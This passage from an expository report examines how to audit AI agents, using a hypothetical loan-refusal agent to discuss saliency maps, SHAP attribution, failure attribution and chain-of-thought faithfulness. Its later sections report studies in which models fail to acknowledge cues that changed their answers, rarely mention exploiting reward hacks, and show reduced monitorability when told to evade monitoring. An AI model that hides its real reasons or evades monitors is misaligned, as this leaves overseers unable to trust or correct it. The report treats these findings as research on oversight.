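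In the small Mastermind game, this weighting reduced the error, though fresh data still worked better. In a small gridworld, the raw weights gave worse results than no weights, and the researchers had to rescale them within each batch to get an improvement. The weights correct only approximately for how often the agent reaches each state, and they can't make up for situations missing from the records. The weighting also requires the bank to have stored the probability the old version gave each action.

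### Saliency maps and altered games

When an agent's input is a picture, researchers often use a *saliency map*, which colours the parts of the picture that most affect the output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examines 46 claims based on such maps, from 11 papers about game-playing agents. Those papers gave further experimental evidence for only three of the claims.

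Most saliency methods blur or cover some pixels, which can produce pictures that the game would never show. Atrey and her co-authors instead changed the game itself, so that the pictures were still normal ones. In Breakout, players use a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The saliency map for one agent was bright around such a gap, which fitted a popular belief that agents learn to aim at gaps. If the agent had learned this, the bright area should have followed the gap when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, but its brightness depended heavily on where the gap was.

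They also studied Amidar, a maze game. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, reset it, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's performance by different amounts, but the maps stayed similar. The maps correctly marked the score as an input that mattered, but they didn't show how the agent used it.

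In the same game, observers thought enemies became brighter on the saliency map as they approached. Atrey and colleagues found no substantial relationship between brightness and distance, either when they measured it over 1,000 frames or when they moved the enemies in an experiment. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods, including LIME, on four games. They started with a fully obscured picture, uncovered pixels in order of the importance each method assigned them, and measured how quickly the agent's output recovered. They did this separately for the estimated value of the situation and for the advantage of the chosen action over the alternatives. The methods' performance differed considerably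 between the two measures, so a map that shows what makes a situation promising may be a poor guide to why the agent chose its action.

*HackAtari* (2024) has since made altered games easier to use by providing 50 variations of 16 Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents' scores dropped across 32 variations of 17 games, including simplifications of the original tasks, and concludes that the agents consistently learn shortcuts. An auditor could use a bank's training simulator in the same way, by changing one fact about a simulated applicant, letting the agent continue to the end of the episode, and recording its actions and return.

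### Splitting the reward

*Reward decomposition* explains an action by the objectives it serves. Atrey and colleagues mention it as an alternative to saliency maps and credit Juozapaitis and others with using it in 2019. It requires a reward that is a sum of meaningful parts. If *r* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃, the expected return *Q* of taking an action and then following the policy is also a sum:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₃(*s*, *a*)

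For the agent that asks for a payslip, the expected amounts in euros might be as follows.

| Action | Interest | Losses from default | Staff time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 900 | −1,000 | −20 | −120 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Ask for a payslip | 600 | −400 | −60 | 140 |

Asking costs 300 euros more in interest and 40 more in staff time than approving at once, but avoids 600 in losses. This comparison explains the delay much better than a list of inputs could, but it doesn't show whether the agent based its estimate of the losses on the applicant's address.

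An auditor can test a decomposition in two ways. She can check how often the agent takes the action with the highest total. The two will always match if the agent chooses actions by comparing these totals, but the match may be much worse if developers fitted the parts afterwards to a separately trained policy. She can also compare each part with the interest, losses and costs that follow in the simulator or in real loans. A correct total doesn't guarantee correct parts, since an agent that overestimates both interest and losses by 500 euros still gets the total right. The estimates also don't measure how likely the decision is to be right.

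### A tree that imitates the policy

Developers can also train a small decision tree to imitate the policy, which is called *distillation*. They run the agent, record its inputs and actions, and fit a tree that predicts the action from the inputs. The tree's mistakes can lead it into situations the agent never reached. Developers can therefore let the tree act, record the action the original policy would take in each new situation, and refit the tree with those actions.

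The finished tree is a readable summary of the policy, showing for example that the agent usually refuses applicants with two missed payments and high debts. Beechey and colleagues object that a simplified model may not represent the agent faithfully, and that larger trees are more faithful but harder to understand.

The usual measure of fidelity is the percentage of states in which the tree and the policy choose the same action. Developers may also let the tree act alone and compare its return with the policy's. Equal returns are weak evidence that they choose the same actions. At the junction with two equally short routes, a tree could turn the other way every time and earn the same return. If a bank expects almost no profit from a group of applicants, a tree could approve applicants in that group whom the agent refuses, with little effect on the return.

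High agreement can also be misleading. Suppose a tree matches the agent on 97% of 10,000 applications, which leaves 300 disagreements. If 240 of these concern the 400 applicants who recently moved from abroad, the tree matches the agent for only 40% of that group. This can easily happen, because a small tree fitted for the best overall agreement will use its few branches on common cases. People who contest a decision may well have unusual circumstances, so the overall figure could be least reliable for the cases auditors examine.

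Small error rates also add up over a run. If a tree picks the same action as the policy on 97% of steps and its errors are independent, it will match the policy on every step of a 20-step run only 54% of the time.

Even if the tree and the agent both refuse the audited applicant, they may do so for different reasons. If most people with missed payments in the records live in the same few districts, a tree that uses missed payments can closely imitate an agent that uses addresses. The auditor should therefore run both on altered copies of this application. If a new address changes the agent's decision but not the tree's, the tree doesn't explain the refusal.

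## Can attribution explain a run of a language-model agent?

Because an agent built on a language model reads and writes text, anyone applying SHAP to it must first decide what counts as an input and how to turn an answer into a number. These choices arise even when the model reads one text and gives one answer. A run of several steps is harder to explain because the mistake may occur well before the decision, as in the example of the wrong date of birth.

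### Dividing a text and scoring an answer

*TokenSHAP* (2024) estimates Shapley values for tokens, the smallest units of text, from a random sample of token combinations. For the loan agent, this would give separate shares to "two", "missed" and "payments", which are hard to interpret. Shares for sentences or whole documents are easier to interpret and take much less computation, but a large share for "credit file" doesn't show whether the missed payments or the high card use mattered. Naudot and colleagues' llmSHAP lets developers choose the units, so a unit can be one fact about the applicant.

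The method scores a free-text answer by comparing it with the model's answer to the full prompt. It removes some of the facts from the prompt, asks the model again and converts both answers into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. A fact gets a large share if removing it makes the answer much less similar to the original.

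This score measures how much the text changed, which may have little to do with the decision. Suppose the agent still refuses the loan when the missed payments are removed from its input, but now gives high card use as the reason. The similarity drops even though the decision is the same. But a refusal and an approval that differ in one word may have very similar text. An auditor of a loan decision would do better to use the proportion of runs that end in refusal.

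Deleting words can distort the attribution. If a file contains "She has not missed any payments", removing "not" reverses the meaning. If the income is missing, the agent may ask for it instead of deciding, so the share assigned to income partly measures how the agent handles incomplete applications. The developers could replace the income with another figure, but they would then have to choose a baseline, as they do for a table of inputs.

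### Random answers and shortcuts

Shapley's formula assumes that each combination of facts has one fixed score. Let *h* be the score from running the model, and suppose there are only two facts, *a* and *b*. Their shares are

φ_a = ½[*h*(*a*) − *h*(∅)] + ½[*h*(*a*, *b*) − *h*(*b*)]

φ_b = ½[*h*(*b*) − *h*(∅)] + ½[*h*(*a*, *b*) − *h*(*a*)].

When we add the two lines, *h*(*a*) and *h*(*b*) cancel, which leaves *h*(*a*, *b*) − *h*(∅), the total to divide. But if the developers run the model again for every term, *h*(*a*) may be 1 in the first line and 0 in the second. The shares then usually don't add up to that total.

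Naudot and colleagues compare four ways to do the calculation. Developers can generate a new answer every time, or store the first answer for each combination of facts and reuse it. They can also slide a window along the text, trying all combinations of, say, three neighbouring facts while leaving the others in place, and then average each fact's results over the windows that contain it. The fourth method, removing one fact at a time, takes the least computation.

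| Method | Model runs for 10 facts | Shares add up to the total | Equal contributions get equal shares | A fact that never changes the score gets zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stored answers | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Window of three facts | At most 64 | No | No | Yes |
| One fact removed at a time | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

Even with stored answers, 20 facts would require over a million runs. The window avoids this exponential growth but makes a fact's share depend on its position. Naudot and colleagues prove this with a game that has four inputs and a total of 2 to divide. Their worked numbers leave out the inputs outside each window, although their algorithm includes them. With those inputs included, the shares are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 3.25 rather than 2. The conclusion still holds, because the first and third inputs play identical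 roles but get 1 and 0.75.

The last two columns are weaker assurances than they seem, because they apply only to the answers that the developers happened to record. Suppose the agent refuses with probability 0.7 whatever the applicant's address is. A run with the address and a run without it will still give different answers 42% of the time, as would any two runs of that agent, and when they do, the address will appear to matter. Anyone who repeats the calculation from the stored answers will get the same chart, including any such chance difference, and may take that as a sign that the chart is reliable.

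Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that stored answers can make a model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers for each combination of facts reduces the noise, and storing the averages also gives shares that add up. However, with 20 answers per combination, ten facts require 20,480 runs.

They tested the methods by giving GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI, lists of symptoms and asking for the most likely disease. They compared each method's shares with those from fresh answers. The shares from stored answers agreed most consistently across prompts with different numbers of symptoms. Results from removing one symptom at a time fluctuated considerably, and those from a window of three were in between. Running time grew exponentially for the two full calculations and roughly linearly for the shortcuts.

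These results show how well the methods reproduce one calculation, which is itself random, but not whether the shares reflect what the model relied on. The measure of agreement, cosine similarity, is also lenient. The shares (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4) rank two facts in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

### A stale credit file

Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Models to Systems* that an explanation of an agent must also cover which tools it uses, how it uses them and how the results influence its behaviour. A small change to the loan case shows why.

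Suppose the agent reads the application at step 1, looks up the customer number at step 2, fetches the credit file at step 3, writes out its reasoning at step 4 and refuses the loan at step 5. The agent decides in March, but the tool at step 3 returned a copy of the file that it had saved in January. That copy still listed the two missed payments, which the credit agency had removed in February because they belonged to someone else.

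The developers compute an attribution over everything in the agent's prompt at step 5, and "two missed payments" gets the largest share. This is correct, since the agent did rely on that line. But an up-to-date file with the same words would have produced the same share, because the calculation uses only the prompt and the model's answers. The attribution can therefore show that the line was influential, but not that it was outdated. The auditor has to compare the stored file with the credit agency's records to find that out.

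If the file contains the words "saved in January", a small attribution share for those words may indicate that the agent ignores dates. That possibility is worth investigating, but someone who already thinks to check the date can read it in the file.

The final prompt, at step 5, also repeats information, because the credit file and the agent's own notes both mention the missed payments. Suppose the refusal score is 0.8 if the prompt contains at least one mention and 0.2 if it contains neither. If the developers remove one mention at a time, each gets zero credit. A sliding window gives the same result if the mentions are too far apart to fit in one window. Exact Shapley values are 0.3 for each, so half of the credit goes to notes that the agent wrote because of the file. To measure the file's whole effect, the auditor has to replace it at step 3 and let the agent rewrite its notes.

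One could instead treat the parts of the system as the players: the component that reads the application, the credit-file tool and the component that decides. Zhu and colleagues object that SHAP needs a meaningful result for every combination of players, but an agent's components depend on one another so strongly that most combinations are undefined or certain to fail. If the system works only when all three are present, SHAP gives each one third of the credit, even if the credit-file tool returned the wrong file.

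This objection is strong for components the system can't work without, but weaker for optional tools and paragraphs in a prompt, because the agent will still produce some answer if developers remove them.

### Finding the step that mattered

An auditor who suspects the credit file can put the correct file into the run at step 3 and let the agent continue. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly defines the decisive step as the earliest one that, if corrected, would turn failure into success when the rest of the run unfolds. In the loan case, the decisive step is step 3.

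*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for finding such errors, uses another definition. The failure step *t*\* is the first step after which every feasible continuation fails:

*t*\* = min { *t* : every feasible continuation of the run after step *t* fails }.

Step 3 doesn't meet this definition if the agent could still have noticed the date at step 4 and requested a new file. The failure became inevitable only at step 5, when the agent refused the loan. Both answers are useful to a bank, since step 3 is what it needs to repair and step 5 shows how long a check could have prevented the refusal. But two auditors who use different definitions may disagree about the same trace without either being wrong.

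Both definitions also assume that success is either certain or impossible, so for an agent with random outputs the auditor has to compare rates. If the agent refuses in 45 of 50 runs continued with the old file and in 6 of 50 continued with the correct one, the file accounts for most of the refusals. For this test, the auditor needs the stored state of the run at step 3 and has to obtain the correct file from outside the run.

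Because reruns take a lot of computation, researchers have also tried asking language models to find the error by reading the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes three procedures. The model can read the whole log at once, judge the steps one at a time, or repeatedly decide which half of the remaining log contains the mistake. With 64 steps, the halving procedure takes six decisions, but if the first is wrong, the model will search the wrong half from then on. None of these procedures would reliably find the stale file if the log recorded only its contents, because the file would look like any other.

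### Fifty airline runs

Chaduvula and colleagues compared attributions with an analysis of traces. They first measured how stable importance rankings were under small changes to the data, using ordinary classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and other jobs. The rank correlation of 0.86 mentioned earlier was for a logistic regression on weighted word counts, a model whose weights a person can read directly. For a small neural network, it was only 0.61, so attribution was noticeably less stable even on a task with one input and one output.

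They then examined agents on two benchmarks. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini handled 50 customer-service tasks, such as rebooking and cancelling flights. In AssistantBench, an agent built on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 tasks that required searching the web. GPT-5 read the traces and labelled each run for six kinds of problem. The results for the airline runs were as follows:

| Problem that GPT-5 flagged | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs | Success rate with the flag | Success rate without it |
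|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the state | 52.6% | 19.4% | 37.5% | 73.5% |
| Actions did not fit the goal | 63.2% | 41.9% | 52% | 72% |
| Did not keep to a plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 50% | 64.3% |
| Did not notice or recover from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 64.3% | 61.1% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% | 70% | 56.7% |

An agent loses track of the state when its picture of the situation no longer matches reality, for example because it relies on an outdated constraint. This was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues describe such failures as slow, because the early steps look reasonable while small inconsistencies accumulate. On AssistantBench, they found faster failures, in which one wrong choice of tool was enough to make the run fail.

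They trained a logistic regression to predict from the six labels whether an airline run had succeeded, then computed SHAP values for the regression. The average absolute values were 0.473 for actions that did not fit the goal, 0.422 for losing track of the state and 0.415 for incorrect tool use. The other three labels averaged 0.122 or less.

A developer could use this ranking to decide which kind of problem to study first, but would need to read it alongside the table. Incorrect tool use ranks third because it was more common in successful runs than in failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that it often reflects minor errors the agent could recover from. They also recognise that these SHAP values are correlational and don't identify what made a particular run fail. The values describe the regression, and computing them required GPT-5 to find the problems in the traces first.

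Some of the published counts don't match the published percentages. Chaduvula and colleagues list 28 successes and 22 failures for the airline agent, but the percentages in the table match 31 successes and 19 failures. With those totals, GPT-5 would have flagged lost state in 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes. No whole numbers out of 22 and 28 give the same percentages. For AssistantBench, they report 2 successes in 33 tasks, which is about 6%, but an accuracy of 17.39%. The public leaderboard page *GPT-4.1 (April 2025)* lists the same 17.39%. No whole number of solved tasks out of 33 gives that figure. It may be an average that includes partial credit, but the airline discrepancy is harder to explain.

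Even with the counts of 31 and 19, the evidence for the main finding is moderate. If lost state were unrelated to success, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test). With six labels, the probability that at least one would stand out this much by chance is up to about 15%, assuming the labels are independent. If GPT-5 had wrongly flagged three of the ten failures, the ratio would fall from 2.7 to 1.9.

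AssistantBench provides much less evidence. GPT-5 flagged a wrong choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither of the two successes. If the flags were unrelated to success, there would still be a 29% chance that neither successful run was flagged.

GPT-5, the judge, could also have looked harder for mistakes in runs that went badly. It saw only the reconstructed traces and the definitions of the problems, but a trace can make it fairly obvious that a run went badly. Chaduvula and colleagues leave human checks to future work. The labels also don't establish causes, because a difficult request could make an agent both lose track of the state and fail. To test whether losing track causes failure, someone would have to correct the agent's picture of the state partway through a run and then continue it.

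The study's comparison of the two approaches is also less direct than its conclusions suggest. Chaduvula and colleagues applied SHAP to labels of whole runs, not to the text that an agent read before a particular action. They therefore show, unsurprisingly, that SHAP on summary labels can't locate a fault, but they don't measure how well attribution works at a single step. Labelled traces have gaps too, as 9 of the 19 failures had no flag for lost state. An auditor can use a flag to decide where to start reading, but shouldn't treat an unflagged run as sound.

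### Attribution at a single step

Attribution is more useful when the auditor asks about a single action by the agent. Suppose she wants to know why the agent used the saved credit file at step 3 instead of requesting a new one. She can hold everything before that step fixed and rerun only the choice of tool. The number to explain is then the proportion of reruns in which the agent chooses the saved file, so she doesn't need to compare the meanings of texts.

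If the prompt at step 3 has four parts, there are 16 combinations, and running each one 50 times takes 800 short runs. She might find that a line in the bank's instructions, such as "Respond within ten seconds", accounts for most of the preference. If removing this line reduces the use of saved copies from 90 in 100 runs to 15, the bank has found something it can change. Chaduvula and colleagues likewise consider SHAP and LIME informative at single steps, provided the developers also record the actions available to the agent and its state when it chose.

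*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats the agent's tools as the players in the Shapley calculation. It runs the agent with different sets of tools and compares each response with the one the agent gives when all tools are available. With eight tools, testing all single removals and about half of the other combinations takes around 130 runs instead of 256. This adds to what a log provides, which is a record of the tools the agent called but not of whether their results made any difference.

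Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o mini on arithmetic, stock prices and encyclopedia questions. With three tools available, the expected tool ranked first for all nine prompts. When she added four irrelevant tools, it ranked first for six of seven. The expected tools had an average share of 0.53 and the irrelevant ones 0.07. An irrelevant tool such as a music player shouldn't affect an answer about a stock price, so 0.07 is a rough estimate of the noise, and a share of that size is weak evidence that a tool affected the answer.

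In another test, removing the highest-ranked tool reduced the similarity to the original response by 0.67 on average, and removing the lowest-ranked tool reduced it by 0.05. Horovicz takes this as evidence that the shares are faithful, but the test is largely circular because the shares also come from removing tools and measuring the same similarity. The prompts were also easy cases in which one tool was clearly right. Horovicz notes that the method doesn't measure how tools work together, account for the order of calls, or cover conversations with several turns. In the loan case, it could show that the credit-file tool mattered a great deal, but it would give the same result whether the file was old or new.

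*SkillShapley* (2026) applies the idea to a written procedure that an agent follows, with each instruction as a player. The score is the agent's performance on a set of tasks, so testing each combination of instructions requires many complete runs. The method limits the number of runs by using stored results and an approximation. A bank could use it to find out which lines of its lending procedure improve decisions on average, but not which line led to the refusal in March.

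### Several agents and one report

Financial auditors may encounter attribution between agents in their own tools. *Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG* (Slany, Amling and colleagues) describes a system in which one agent predicts a company's yearly stock return from economic indicators and another predicts the average return of its sector. Each prediction comes with an importance score for each indicator. A language model then writes a comparison for the auditor.

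The auditor can inspect the explanation of each prediction but can't tell how much the final text draws on either prediction. Slany and colleagues call this the explanation paradox. They propose removing one agent's contribution, having the language model write the text again, and measuring how much the meaning changes. An agent's importance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the new text and the original. In their illustration, a similarity of 0.1 without the first agent's contribution gives that agent an importance of 0.9.

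The test covered 100 companies and five tasks. Two tasks involved interpreting a single prediction, and three involved a comparison that was neutral, emphasised the company or emphasised the sector. Generally, removing a contribution that should matter increased the measured importance, as expected. But the sector agent tended to score lower than the company agent, and the scores only partly reflected the wording of the task. The scores also didn't add up to the effect of removing all the contributions.

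Slany and colleagues call their results preliminary. They used public stock-market data rather than audit files, did not compare their method with alternatives, and warn that correlated contributions could distort the scores. Such correlation could be a serious problem in an audit. If two agents both report that a customer is insolvent, each report may appear unimportant, like the two mentions of the missed payments. The auditor can detect this by removing both reports together.

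A low score could still be useful to the auditor. If the text is supposed to compare a company with its sector but hardly changes when the sector's results are missing, she has reason to check whether the comparison uses them. A high score means that the text depends on an agent's results, and she then has to check whether those results are correct.

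## Can the agent's own account of its reasons be believed?

The file on the refused loan contains the agent's account of its reasons, in its written working and in its letter to the applicant. An auditor can read both in a minute, while computing an attribution may take hundreds of model runs. But a stated reason can be plausible but false, and researchers have measured how often models' explanations leave out something that changed the answer.

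### Three texts about one refusal

A *chain of thought* is the working that a model writes before its answer or action. Each word becomes input for the words that follow, so the chain of thought can influence the decision. It is evidence of which considerations were available to the model, but some of them may not have affected the decision, and others that the model didn't write down may have.

A bank may also show the auditor a rationale requested after the decision. When someone asks the agent why it refused the loan, the model generates a plausible reply from the text of the case and what it has learned about how lenders justify refusals. The reply can't have influenced the refusal, because it was written afterwards. At most, it is evidence of how the agent would treat similar cases, which the auditor can check by running such cases through the agent. The same is true of the letter to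 the applicant.

Some vendors withhold the chain of thought and release only a summary. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Suppose an agent considered an applicant's address in its chain of thought, dismissed it and then came back to it. The summary might read, "I considered the applicant's credit history and income." An auditor can learn from this roughly what the chain of thought covered, but can't conclude that the address never came up. Li and colleagues didn't test vendors' summaries, so their work doesn't establish how often such omissions happen.

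### Planting a cue

Nobody has a complete list of what influences a model's answer, so researchers add one influence themselves and look for it in the text.

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the one suggested by the cue.
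4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the number of cases that pass the fourth step divided by the number that pass the third. A low rate shows that the texts leave out something that mattered, but a high rate doesn't show that they are complete, because a text that mentions the planted cue may still omit other influences.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and others, 2023) introduced this kind of test. *Position* (Guo, Wu and Yiu) repeats the result that only one of 426 biased outputs explicitly acknowledged the biasing feature.

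Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and others at Anthropic tested two of these models by inserting six types of hint into multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an auditor shouldn't take length as a good sign. When training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, their chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

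Young repeated the test with 498 questions and 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models changed their answer to follow the cue in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the text acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters in use explained very little of the difference between models. Young's two ways of scoring the texts gave quite different results for some cues.

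| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data with the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

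In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. In the other, a phrase such as "the professor believes" was enough to count as acknowledging the expert, and three models judged only the texts without such a phrase. Nearly all the texts acknowledged the expert by this looser standard, but only about half did by the stricter one. An auditor who searches thousands of chains of thought for the word "address" will face the same problem, because a mention doesn't show that the address affected the decision.

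DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the rates differ because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the tests, and his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with hints and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

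### How much reaches the letter

An applicant normally sees only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched 10,506 cases from the same experiment for cue-related words, checking the chain of thought and the final answer separately.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

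OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme example. Its chain of thought contained such words in 93% of 819 cases, but none of its visible answers did.

This doesn't show that the models concealed anything. The prompt told them to select one answer, so there was little reason to discuss the cue in the reply. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which can appear in a long text by chance. But the result is a good reason for an auditor to ask for the model's written reasoning as well as its chosen answer.

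### Cues from tools

In these experiments, the cue was part of the question, whereas a lending agent gets much of its information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes a difference. It used 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, including several from 2026. The models answered questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and also received information about the user's preference. This information came either in the user's message or in a tool result, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

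Under Gema and colleagues' strict standard, the chain of thought had to state a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, answers that followed the preference met this standard less often when the information came from a tool than when identical wording came in a message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. These answers also met the standard less often when the model had to infer the preference.

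To measure how often a preference shapes an answer without any such statement, they use

unstated share = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state it).

If half of all answers follow the preference and 40% of those state it, the unstated share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. For every model, this share was higher when the information came from a tool than from the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the two shares by at most 7 percentage points.

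Some of these answers may match the preference by coincidence, since each question had only two sides. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. Another limitation is that they wrote the tool call into the conversation themselves, so the models didn't choose to make it. Still, the result held for every model. In the loan case, if a remark in the credit file influenced the agent, its working may be less likely to show this than if the same remark had been in the bank's request.

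### The newest commercial models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a decline in *monitorability*, or how well someone can detect a certain behaviour from what a model writes. Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, but OpenAI still concludes that people need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

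Some safety experts also worry about Astra's design, a *looped Transformer*, which passes its internal results through the same layers several times so it can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that the experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

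### Stated reasons beside SHAP values

Two studies by overlapping teams compare language models' statements about credit with SHAP values. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. They asked three small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to estimate the probability that each loan would be repaid. They also asked whether each input would affect the outcome positively, negatively or not at all, and compared the replies with SHAP values for two inputs. All three models stated that a higher ratio of debt to income made repayment less likely, but high ratios counted in favour of repayment in Gemma's SHAP values.

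The second study, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), gives overall agreement rates. It covers four models and three datasets: 7,027 Polish companies (some of which went bankrupt), 79,206 loan applications, and 23,001 licensed finance employees in Hong Kong. For each numerical input, the researchers calculated the correlation between its value and its SHAP value over a sample of 250 cases. They called the effect positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if below −0.1 and neutral otherwise, then compared this label with the model's reply.

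| Model | Bankruptcy (20 inputs) | Loan repayment (12 inputs) | Licence expiry (15 inputs) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.0% | 66.7% | 40.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0% | 58.3% | 53.3% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 29.4% |

These figures are for prompts that also asked for a short explanation. When the prompts didn't ask for one, the averages ranged from 25.0% to 50.0%. Random guessing would give 33%. Over all 188 comparisons in the table, the replies and the SHAP values agreed 78 times, or 41%.

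The models' accounts of themselves were not necessarily wrong in the other 59%. The prompt asked what impact each input would have "on the classification task", without showing a particular case. This can reasonably be read as a question about companies rather than about the model's own predictions. The reply "higher profits make bankruptcy less likely" may be true of companies even if the model's own estimates move the other way.

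The SHAP values could also be at fault. The researchers estimated them from four random orderings and five reference cases, and acknowledge that other choices might change the result. A single correlation can also miss the effect of an input that raises the score up to a point and lowers it beyond that. The correlation may be close to zero, and the method will then classify an important input as neutral.

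Agreement is equally hard to interpret, because if a model repeats common knowledge about debt, its description of its own behaviour will often be correct by luck. An auditor can check the description without SHAP by taking one application, setting the debt ratio to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in turn, and recording the model's estimates. If the estimates rise with the debt ratio, the description is wrong for that applicant.

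### Writing up another model's decision

A bank might keep an ordinary scoring model and use a language model only to write the letters. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this arrangement in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*. They trained two scoring models on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 inputs, one a logistic regression and the other an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They then asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rank the inputs by importance for individual loans.

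When the prompt contained the correct ranking, the language models copied it correctly in all but one of 3,000 outputs. The exception changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". In a letter, this would misstate the applicant's record, but a program that compares the names with the bank's list would catch it. The models didn't have to write any sentences in this test, so it doesn't show that a language model would correctly describe how each input affected the decision.

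In the second test, the language models received the applicant's data and the predicted probability of default, but no ranking. They had to name the four most important inputs.

| | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap with the correct four, no examples | 6–20% | 10–23% |
| Average overlap with two worked examples | 18–52% | 20–38% |
| Four inputs chosen at random | 17% | 17% |

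Without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than chance on the logistic regression. They had no access to the scoring model, so they could only guess which inputs would matter to a lender.

The reference ranking may also have contributed. For the logistic regression, Geng and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the applicant's value, which amounts to using a baseline of zero. Unless they had rescaled the inputs first, credit scores would rank high for almost everyone, because nobody has a score near zero.

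Even so, a bank shouldn't let a language model choose the reasons in a refusal letter. The model would tend to pick reasons that sound right for a lender, a practice the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned against in its circulars. Once the bank has computed and checked the reasons, it can reasonably use the model to put them into words.

### When the task requires written working

Some researchers find that models' explanations are more useful than the cue tests suggest. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model tried to predict how another would answer a related question. The other model's explanation improved these predictions for every model tested. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations also help people make such predictions, although the benefit depends on how researchers construct the related questions.

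These results are compatible with the cue tests. The letter about missed payments might help an auditor correctly predict how the agent treats most applicants with poor credit files and still omit the address that changed this decision.

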